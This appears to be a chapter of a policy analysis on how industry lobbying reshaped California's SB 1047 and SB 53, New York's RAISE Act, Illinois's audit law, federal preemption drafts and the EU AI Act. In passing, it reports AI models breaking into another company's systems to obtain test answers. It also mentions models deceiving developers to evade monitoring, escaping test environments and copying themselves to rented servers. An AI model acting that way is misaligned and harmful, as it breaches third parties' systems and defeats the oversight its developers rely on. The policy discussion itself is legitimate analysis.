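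## How three American bills changed under lobbying

The testing clause now requires detailed records, incident reports and an auditor chosen at random, so companies will try to change it as soon as a legislator introduces it. Three recent bills show what changes they may ask for and get. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, California's SB 1047, in 2024. The other two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, followed it and became law.

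### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version. Before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model could enable mass casualties or comparable harm. It had to certify any finding of safety under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule out the danger had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not begin training. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards and review the certificates.

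Much of the industry objected. Transformer's *Wiener* lists opponents including the trade association TechNet, the AI Alliance (backed by Meta and IBM) and partners at Andreessen Horowitz. In August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

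Wiener tried to reassure startups by limiting the bill to models that cost at least $100 million to train. The June amendments, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), added third-party audits from 2028 and removed an exemption for models that a developer had judged safe in advance. The bill therefore became stricter in some ways while companies were lobbying against it.

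On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill, but would if the legislature made all the changes it listed. It wanted every large developer to publish a safety protocol whose contents the state would not prescribe. Until a catastrophe happened or was imminent, the state would enforce only the duties to have a protocol, follow it and be honest about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which rules would work. It had spent months writing its own policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

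The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed in late August.

| Duty | Earlier text | Who wanted a change, and in what words | Text as passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | developer must be able to shut the model down | open-source developers, who feared what the Assembly committee called an "immutable kill switch" | covers only models and copies "controlled by a developer" | clarified |
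| Standard of care | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger, then "reasonable assurance" against it | Anthropic: "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement" | "reasonable care" | easier to meet |
| Enforcement before harm | fines of up to 10% of development cost, then 30%, even if nobody was hurt | Anthropic: hold companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" | fines mostly after harm or imminent risk; court orders at any time | narrowed |
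| New agency | a Frontier Model Division | Anthropic: "Eliminate the Frontier Model Division" | a nine-member board, with an existing agency issuing the rules | partly replaced |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | Anthropic: 15 days | within 72 hours | unchanged |

The change in the standard of care matters more than it may appear. A developer has to be more or less right about its model to exclude a danger or give assurance against it, but it can take reasonable care, by behaving as a careful developer would, and still turn out to be wrong. The final bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. The bill also kept a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

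The legislature arguably limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that published no protocol, or lied about its protocol, before any harm occurred. Under the final text, the attorney general could seek a court order against such a company, but in most cases could not fine it unless somebody had suffered harm or was about to.

Anthropic's letter listed six main changes, and the legislature made four of them at least in large part. It narrowed early enforcement, made the protocol's quality count in court, dropped the new division and removed a section on uniform prices for computing power. It kept identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power and did not narrow the whistleblower protections. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's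 own version, and that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs".

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, though he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

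None of these reasons concerns the shutdown duty, the audits or the new board. The concession to startups may even have made the bill easier to criticize. The March draft had also covered models that performed about as well as the largest ones on common benchmarks, however little computing power they took to train, but the final bill covered only models that were expensive to train. Keeping the benchmark test would have partly answered Newsom's objection, though it would still have missed many small specialized models.

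Other pressures could also explain the veto. Pho reports that eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening over a state bill. A governor may also have reasons for a veto that are left out of the veto message because they would be hard to defend in public.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) notes that Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was at first largely a whistleblower bill. After the group recommended more transparency in June 2025, Wiener added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. His July announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes these additions. The expanded bill never included SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases or its shutdown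 duty.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It required developers spending at least $100 million on training to publish a protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster (Salib, 2025, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite followed in March 2026.

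| Duty | Earlier text | Who wanted a change, and in what words | Text now in force or due to take effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: audits | yearly, from 2030 | business groups: "opposed unless amended" (their position on the whole bill) | none | removed |
| SB 53: whistleblowers | all employees, and outside firms that work on catastrophic risk | Anthropic had objected that SB 1047 covered "anything from data labelers to food vendors" | employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | narrowed |
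| RAISE: release ban | no release if the risk of disaster is unreasonable | the legal scholar Kevin Frazier found terms such as "unreasonable" ambiguous, by Salib's account | none | removed |
| RAISE: penalties | $10 million to $30 million | Hochul wanted a law closer to California's | up to $1 million, then $3 million | cut by nine-tenths |

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that SB 53 require audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted amendments. By September the legislature had dropped the audit requirement.

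SB 53 also dropped most of SB 1047's liability provisions. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages and would have voided contracts in which a developer shifted its liability to customers. Its fines would have risen with the size of the model, so a developer that used $1 billion of computing power for training would have risked a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

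SB 53 looks a lot like Anthropic's 2024 proposal without the liability, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which the legislature had refused the year before. But Anthropic had called liability the core of its proposal. Its August letter warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes somewhat further than disapproval by fining companies that break their frameworks, but it does little about a framework that is weak from the start.

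Whistleblower protection matters most where outsiders can't see what a company is doing. Under the July text, a developer could not have used a contract to stop an outside tester hired to look for dangerous capabilities from reporting a problem to the attorney general. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on another team who happens to find a hidden test result may now have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily of dangers that break no law.

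Legislators made a less visible change to the definition of a critical safety incident. The July definition included any unauthorized access to a model's weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and any model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring, unless the developer was testing for this. The enacted law requires death or injury in the first two cases, and evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the third. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to meet the July definition, since breaking into a company's systems plausibly damages its property. A developer whose weights are stolen now has no duty under this definition to tell the state until somebody gets hurt or the theft leads to a catastrophe.

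The lawmakers strengthened other parts. California and New York both lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. New York kept the 72-hour deadline in its rewrite and created an oversight office that large developers pay for, although one of Anthropic's main complaints about SB 1047 had been that it would create a new agency.

The cut in New York's penalties may matter less than it looks. If holding back a model would cost a developer $50 million, as in the earlier invented example, even a $30 million fine would be too small to change its decision. Removing the release ban matters more, because only the ban would have made a dangerous release unlawful even when the developer had followed its own plan.

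### How to judge an amendment

Companies describe almost every change they want as a clarification. A legislator can test that by comparing the two texts.

1. Could a company lawfully do something under the new text that the old one forbade? If so, the amendment removes a duty.
2. If not, would fewer people be able to discover a breach or act on it? Then the amendment changes who can check the duty.
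3. If neither is true, or if the old text demanded something impossible or absurd, the amendment probably corrects an error.

It then helps to ask whether an expert with no stake in the bill would have raised the same problem, and whether they would have chosen this solution or a narrower one. Experts often disagree about which safety measures work, but they can more easily agree that a sentence in a bill covers people or events it shouldn't.

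Salib argues that many objections to SB 1047 and RAISE would apply to any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited staff. Objections of that kind are not enough to justify an amendment.

**SB 1047's exception for public information.** The final bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Without this exception, a developer might have been liable because its model told a terrorist a fact found in any chemistry textbook. Salib, who supported the bill, counts the exception among the improvements its sponsors made in response to criticism. It corrected a flaw in the bill, and a neutral expert would probably have asked for it too, though perhaps with a sentence on models that assemble scattered public facts into usable instructions.

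**SB 1047's shutdown duty.** The June draft's definition of a shutdown included "a covered model" without saying who controlled it. Read literally, this could have required a developer to switch off copies that other people had downloaded, which a developer can't do. The committee said it had never meant this, and the final text limits the duty to models the developer controls. The amendment corrects a real error, though it doesn't make open models safer.

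**SB 1047's limit on fines.** The amendment left developers' duties unchanged but removed the state's simplest way of enforcing them before anyone got hurt. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill's supporters defended the change as a response to concerns about premature enforcement that "still protects public safety". Fines under a vague standard of care were a real concern, but the amendment went further than it needed to. Failure to publish a protocol is easy to prove, and Anthropic itself had offered to leave that failure open to early enforcement.

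Dropping the audits from SB 53 left the state to check compliance and find breaches itself. The shortage of auditors was a good reason to wait, but the committee had already allowed a delay of more than four years. An expert who still worried about the shortage could have suggested starting with the two or three largest developers.

The amendment to SB 53's incident definition removed the duty to report unauthorized access unless it caused an injury, which defeats the purpose of an early warning. A neutral expert might have wanted some narrowing, since "unauthorized access" could include an employee who opened the wrong folder, but it would have been enough to exclude access that the developer could show was accidental and harmless.

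Deleting RAISE's ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" also removed a duty, though neutral experts would probably disagree about whether the ban was too vague. Some would say that "unreasonable risk" gives a developer too little guidance, and others that every negligence case relies on similar words. The deletion is hard to describe as a clarification, because the rewrite didn't replace the ban with a clearer limit.

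### Why Illinois kept its audits and OpenAI changed its mind

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template as the other two state laws, but it kept its yearly audit requirement. The late start date can't fully explain this, because Illinois requires audits from 2028, and California's legislators cut an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030.

The scope of the audit may matter more. Under SB 1047, auditors would have assessed compliance with all of a developer's safety duties, including the vague duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic worried that such audits might miss the core safety issues. The Illinois audit is narrower. By 2026, California already required the largest developers to publish a framework, so the Illinois audit added one duty to a familiar set. A company that expects to keep its promises loses little from an audit, and may gain if the audit exposes a rival that breaks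 its own.

The governors also handled the bills differently. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, which gave Wiener a strong reason to write the next one cautiously. Hochul made a rewrite a condition of her signature, while Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill with the audit requirement in it. With only a few bills to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the governors and how much from the companies.

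Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 ten days before the public heard of the Hugging Face attack, so the attack does not explain what happened there. It probably did prompt OpenAI to ask California, on August 21, 2026, to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

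By the method above, this amendment adds a duty and fills a gap, and a neutral expert would very likely have asked for something similar. But OpenAI proposed a narrow definition, which covers only conduct that could both "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, since the models were trying to get the answers to a test. It fits less well when a model escapes its test environment and deletes a stranger's files without reading them, or copies itself to a rented server. The legislature could accept the amendment but change "and" to "or", so that meeting either condition would be enough.

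OpenAI had several reasons to ask. It had already disclosed the attack, so a duty to monitor for such events would add little to what it now had to spend. The duty would also bind competitors, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days. A company facing public anger gains from being seen to support regulation. Its staff may also have learned something from watching their models break into another company. More than one of these motives may have applied, and a legislator can judge the text without knowing which was strongest.

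OpenAI had endorsed the shared state framework as a basis for federal law in June, so its position had begun to shift before the attack. Companies seem to have become more willing to accept duties they can fulfill with their own staff and under their own plans. Most of the provisions that disappeared from these bills let a court, an agency, an auditor or a whistleblower decide whether a company had done enough. Illinois's audit is the main exception, though the auditor still measures the company largely against the company's own framework.

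Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original draft. He has a point on incident reporting, because SB 1047 covered a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, even if no one was injured. But it did require that the event "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether an incident met that test.

None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes. The appropriations committee might have cut the Frontier Model Division anyway to save money, and legislators might already have noticed two of the other problems that Anthropic raised. In that case, Anthropic would still have received four of its six main requests, but its letter would have caused only one of those changes. Supporters also made changes willingly. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener quoted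 a representative of one of the bill's sponsors, who credited "months of constructive engagement" with industry, academics and open-source developers.

The best evidence of influence is a specific request followed by matching words in the bill, especially when the legislature explains why it agreed. The SB 1047 record has some evidence of this kind, in Anthropic's letters and the supporters' overview. The evidence that lobbying shaped SB 53's late amendments is weaker, because public positions such as "opposed unless amended" don't show which clause a lobbyist discussed in private. Comparing drafts can also understate influence. It would miss the effect of lobbying if Wiener left a release ban out of SB 53's first draft because he expected companies to fight it and Newsom to veto it.

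### The testing clause in committee

Suppose that a developer's lobbyist proposes four amendments to the testing clause.

| Proposed amendment | What it does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Start the 72-hour deadline when the developer has enough facts to believe a break-in happened | corrects an error, since "finding out" could mean the first ambiguous alert | accept |
| Let developers delete stored copies of their most dangerous models after six months | weakens later checks, but reduces the risk of theft | accept if the auditor has finished testing |
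| Let the developer choose its auditor from an approved list | changes who can check | refuse |
| Report escapes only if they "materially increase catastrophic risk" | removes a duty | refuse |

The drafter should also repair an omission. The clause lets the auditor interview staff in private, but doesn't protect anyone who speaks up. SB 53's July text suggests how to include outsiders without covering every food vendor:

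> A developer may not punish, sue or threaten any employee, or any contractor or outside tester whose work concerns its models, for telling the regulator or the auditor about something the person reasonably believes is a breach of this law or a risk of severe harm. No contract may prevent such a report. The 72 hours for reporting a break-in begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe it happened.

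A lobbyist will probably ask to limit this to employees who work on safety. That would exclude an engineer who ran a training job and noticed that somebody had switched off the monitoring.

A sponsor who has to concede something to win the last votes usually gives up least by accepting a later start date. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 unless the legislature acts again, whereas a developer that wins the right to choose its own auditor keeps that right until a majority votes to remove it.

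## How companies influence the rules, and what limits them

Besides proposing amendments to provisions like the testing clause, companies affect which bills legislators write, which experts they consult and who wins the next election. Social scientists have studied this influence in other industries for decades, and their work can help a drafter tell useful advice from regulatory capture.

### Two ways for a company to gain

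In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a state can do things a company can't, such as keeping new competitors out. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 for 100 million customers, giving five companies an extra $20 million each. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any customer will write a letter to save a dollar. Stigler tested his theory on American states' truck weight limits in the 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits because trucks competed for their freight, while farmers who used trucks wanted loose ones. States with more trucks on farms tended to have looser limits.

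In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how two very different groups supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists had moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted their legal competitors closed for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, which the bootleggers could not have done. This alliance is a reason to read the details of a law closely, since the two groups will want different exemptions, though it doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong.

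*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture in AI regulation as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company has not captured a legislature if it persuades the legislature to pass a good rule, or if it lobbies for a bad rule and fails.

Critics accuse AI companies of wanting strict rules to hold back their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as a strategy for regulatory capture. In 2026, when Anthropic complained to the government that the Chinese company Alibaba had extracted information from its models, some researchers said they suspected Anthropic really wanted a ban on Chinese models with downloadable weights.

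Anthropic's main answer is that the laws it supports don't burden small companies. When it endorsed California's SB 53, it pointed to the bill's exemptions for startups. Arithmetic partly supports this defense. A compliance cost of $10 million a year (an invented figure) is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. If the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, this cost is less than 2% of revenue for every company covered. But a revenue threshold doesn't help a large developer of open models if the law requires something it can't do at any price, such as switching off copies that other people have downloaded.

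*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, opposes a central AI regulator but finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It argues that a greater risk comes from the many other groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, which might press a regulator to protect them.

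The opposite charge is that companies want weak rules or none. It has more support among the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Most of them worried about weak regulation, and only three discussed companies using the rules against competitors. Companies usually reply that nobody yet knows which measures work, so strict rules would probably require the wrong ones. That is often true, as the disagreements among safety researchers show, but it doesn't explain why a company would also oppose having to disclose what it knows.

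A law can also be weak and hurt rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. SB 53 fits this description quite well, since Anthropic wrote that it and many other frontier companies already followed the practices the bill would "formalize". The law can still be worth having, because it makes those practices harder for the companies to abandon later.

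### How the influence works

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, research and civil society. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that called it important, of 17 |
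|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The counts show what these experts noticed, not how much each channel changed the law. The interviews also took place before any of the three state laws existed. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

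**Drafting text.** A legislative office with a few overworked staff may gladly accept a finished bill. Whoever writes the first draft decides which questions are debated later. Published company policies can have a similar effect. Some of the experts worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 were setting the agenda for regulation. The safety frameworks in the three state laws suggest these experts were right, although the policies also gave legislators something concrete to build on.

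According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), fast-moving industries with a few rich companies are especially prone to capture because policymakers know they lack expertise and turn to those who have it, mostly the companies. A former staffer compared arguing with the companies about technical details to arguing with the military about strategy, because the other side has all the statistics. The staffer also recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, former senior officials, who mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer, making it hard for legislators to accept only the helpful part.

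Companies can influence the rules by funding research. Universities rarely own enough computing power to study large models, so academics depend on companies for access. A company can find researchers who already agree with it and give them professorships, advisory posts and a larger audience, without having to pay anyone to change their mind.

**Hiring officials.** Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized the technology industry, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The interviewees disagreed about how much such hiring mattered in early 2024, but several expected it to matter more once there were rules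 to interpret, because the people who had written them would be valuable to the companies.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps how AI companies interfere with regulation. The most common arguments it found were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The study also found lobbying, donations, former officials in company jobs, and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. Retaliation hardly features in the interviews from 2024, perhaps because there were few laws to fight over then.

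### Lobbying budgets and campaign money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024.

These sums are small compared with what the industry now spends on elections. Much of that spending goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national rules for AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set up separate committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group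 that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

The two sides are unequal, and both depend on money from the AI industry. A legislator who wants stronger rules and accepts help from Public First Action is relying indirectly on Anthropic, which those rules would cover. This gives the legislator a reason to hesitate before voting for a duty that Anthropic opposes, though it doesn't make the support corrupt.

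Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Many of its advertisements attacked his past work at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities, rather than his AI bill, so the race is a poor test of what voters think of AI regulation. But the advertisements may have influenced other legislators, who could see that sponsoring such a bill might bring attacks on them too. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave an earlier example, saying that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

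### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37 pages never mention Anthropic. But a spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The draft was unfinished, with blanks for some of the penalties and an empty findings section.

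The draft would make the Department of Commerce the national regulator of frontier AI. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and have outside evaluators examine their models every 180 days. The threshold for a frontier model would be 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. On these points, the draft is stricter than SB 53.

It is much weaker on what happens when an evaluator finds something dangerous. The government could block a model only if all of these were true:

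- The model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk.
- The risk is of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.
- The harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
- A federal court in Washington agrees. It could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

A model that had broken into one company's systems and done limited damage would probably not qualify, unless Commerce could show that something far worse was about to happen.

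The evaluators are another weak point. They would register with Commerce, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that they could certify themselves. The developer could also pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. As in Gujarat, an auditor who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to please the client. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

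The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has standards and licensing for evaluators. Both texts would preempt California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws while leaving child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.

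Hashim also objects that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any improvement would require another act of Congress. But he thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. A drafter could reasonably copy those provisions into a stronger bill.

Anthropic had taken a firmer position in public. In June it had called for "more serious and binding regulation" and said that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). Three days after the leak, Hashim reported that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, had admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

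Cimino's full reply appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino says that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the text did not include everything the company wants. He says that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down. He adds that the threshold for blocking came from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider it, though he makes no similar concession about the court's role.

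### Whether a court should decide first

The draft would have the court decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin points out that it would not have to consider the harm the model might do if it weren't blocked. That omission is easy to fix, but people also disagree about whether the government should have to go to court at all before it acts.

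The best argument for making the government go to court before it blocks a model is that officials can abuse the power to block. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export control directive that led the company to take its models Mythos and Fable 5 offline for everyone. Anthropic later argued that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent process. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but an administration could also threaten a company that had criticized it, or a company with friends in government could have a competitor's model blocked. Court review protects against this form of capture. Bullock (2026), though a critic of the draft, also says in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government's existing powers to block a model provide too little due process.

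The argument against this is mainly about time. Cimino compares the draft's procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replies that those hazards are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He adds that even under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. He wants the government to be able to block the model immediately and argue afterwards. He also points out that Commerce might know only what an evaluator chosen by the developer had told it.

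Suppose, using invented figures, that blocking a safe model for a week costs its developer and customers $500 million, while leaving a dangerous model running for that week would do $100 billion in damage. Blocking first is then better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5%. A court that required proof of an imminent disaster would demand far more certainty than that.

But the calculation assumes that officials want only to prevent harm. An official who wants a political favor can threaten to block a safe model, and the company, facing the same $500 million loss, might give in before a judge heard the case. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator block a model for a few days if it gave written reasons, but require a court's approval to extend the block. The company would still lose some money if the regulator was wrong.

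### Who may legislate

Federal law can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. Companies have mostly asked for a ceiling on AI safety rules, and Congress has argued since 2025 about whether to set one.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the freeze argued that fifty sets of rules would be unworkable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said he would rather have a federal law requiring only transparency than "intrusive state regimes" with audits, liability and even criminal penalties, according to the magazine Reason. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the freeze in *The New York Times* and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.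 On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

Supporters then tried to attach a freeze to the annual defense bill. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, thought this was unlikely to succeed and explained that an ordinary bill would need about seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't preempt a state law by executive order. By 2026 advocates of preemption had to offer some federal rules in exchange.

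| Proposal | What states would lose | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of 2025 | most AI laws, for ten years | nothing comparable |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | safety frameworks, incident reports, outside verification, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | laws on frontier AI, including the three state acts | audits by licensed evaluators, incident reports, risk assessments |
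| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | laws on safety disclosure, incidents and evaluation, and the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | similar duties, with evaluators who certify themselves |

The Great American AI Act was drafted by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said in a document that the June draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing those laws and preempting them. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards, and a developer that broke them would have risked penalties of up to $1 million a day.

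The penalty would have been much larger than California's, and the draft would have extended the duties to developers in all fifty states. Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that, as written, it would do more harm than good. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling.

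The case for a single standard is strongest for paperwork, since filing three incident forms with three deadlines doesn't make anyone safer than filing one. It is weaker for how much safety the law requires, because states learn from each other. Illinois could not have added its audit to California's template if Congress had stopped states from changing that template in 2025.

The timing of preemption also matters. In its critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress can preempt state laws in a sentence, but evaluation methods and certified assessors will take years to develop. If Commerce needed two years to get ready, a three-year preemption would leave no state or federal checks for most of that time. Congress could avoid the gap by preempting each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

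### Lobbying in Europe

The EU ended up with more rules for general-purpose models than it began with. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, hardly mentioned such models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for them, and companies opposed this. Industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission held in 2023, according to figures in Wei and colleagues' study. The study also reports attempts to raise the compute threshold and widen the exemption for open-source models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules; France and Germany had promising AI companies of their own.

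The final Act made the duties binding, against their wishes. But companies won some relief for open models, and lawmakers left most of the detail to a Code of Practice.

Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from about a thousand participants. The large developers also had their own workshops with these experts, and campaign groups complained that this gave them privileged access. The complaint has some merit, though the experts could hardly have written workable rules on testing without talking to the people who run the tests. When the code appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, so a boycott was less of a threat to the experts than it might have been.

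That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. It moved the start of rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and gave AI in regulated products until August 2028. The EU has since postponed parts of the Act, but the duties for general-purpose models began on time.

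The companies therefore got much of what they had asked for on high-risk uses and little on frontier models. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late, so a government might have postponed those rules even without the companies' letter or any other lobbying. The duties for general-purpose models depended less on the missing standards, since the code was ready.

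### How often lobbying works

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington, chosen largely at random from what lobbyists were working on. After four years, policy on about 60% of them had not changed. The side with more money won only slightly more often than chance would predict. Money probably matters more than this suggests, because wealthy interests often lobby on both sides of an issue and may already have obtained the policies they are defending. But the study shows that changing a law is difficult even for rich organizations, and that preventing change is much easier.

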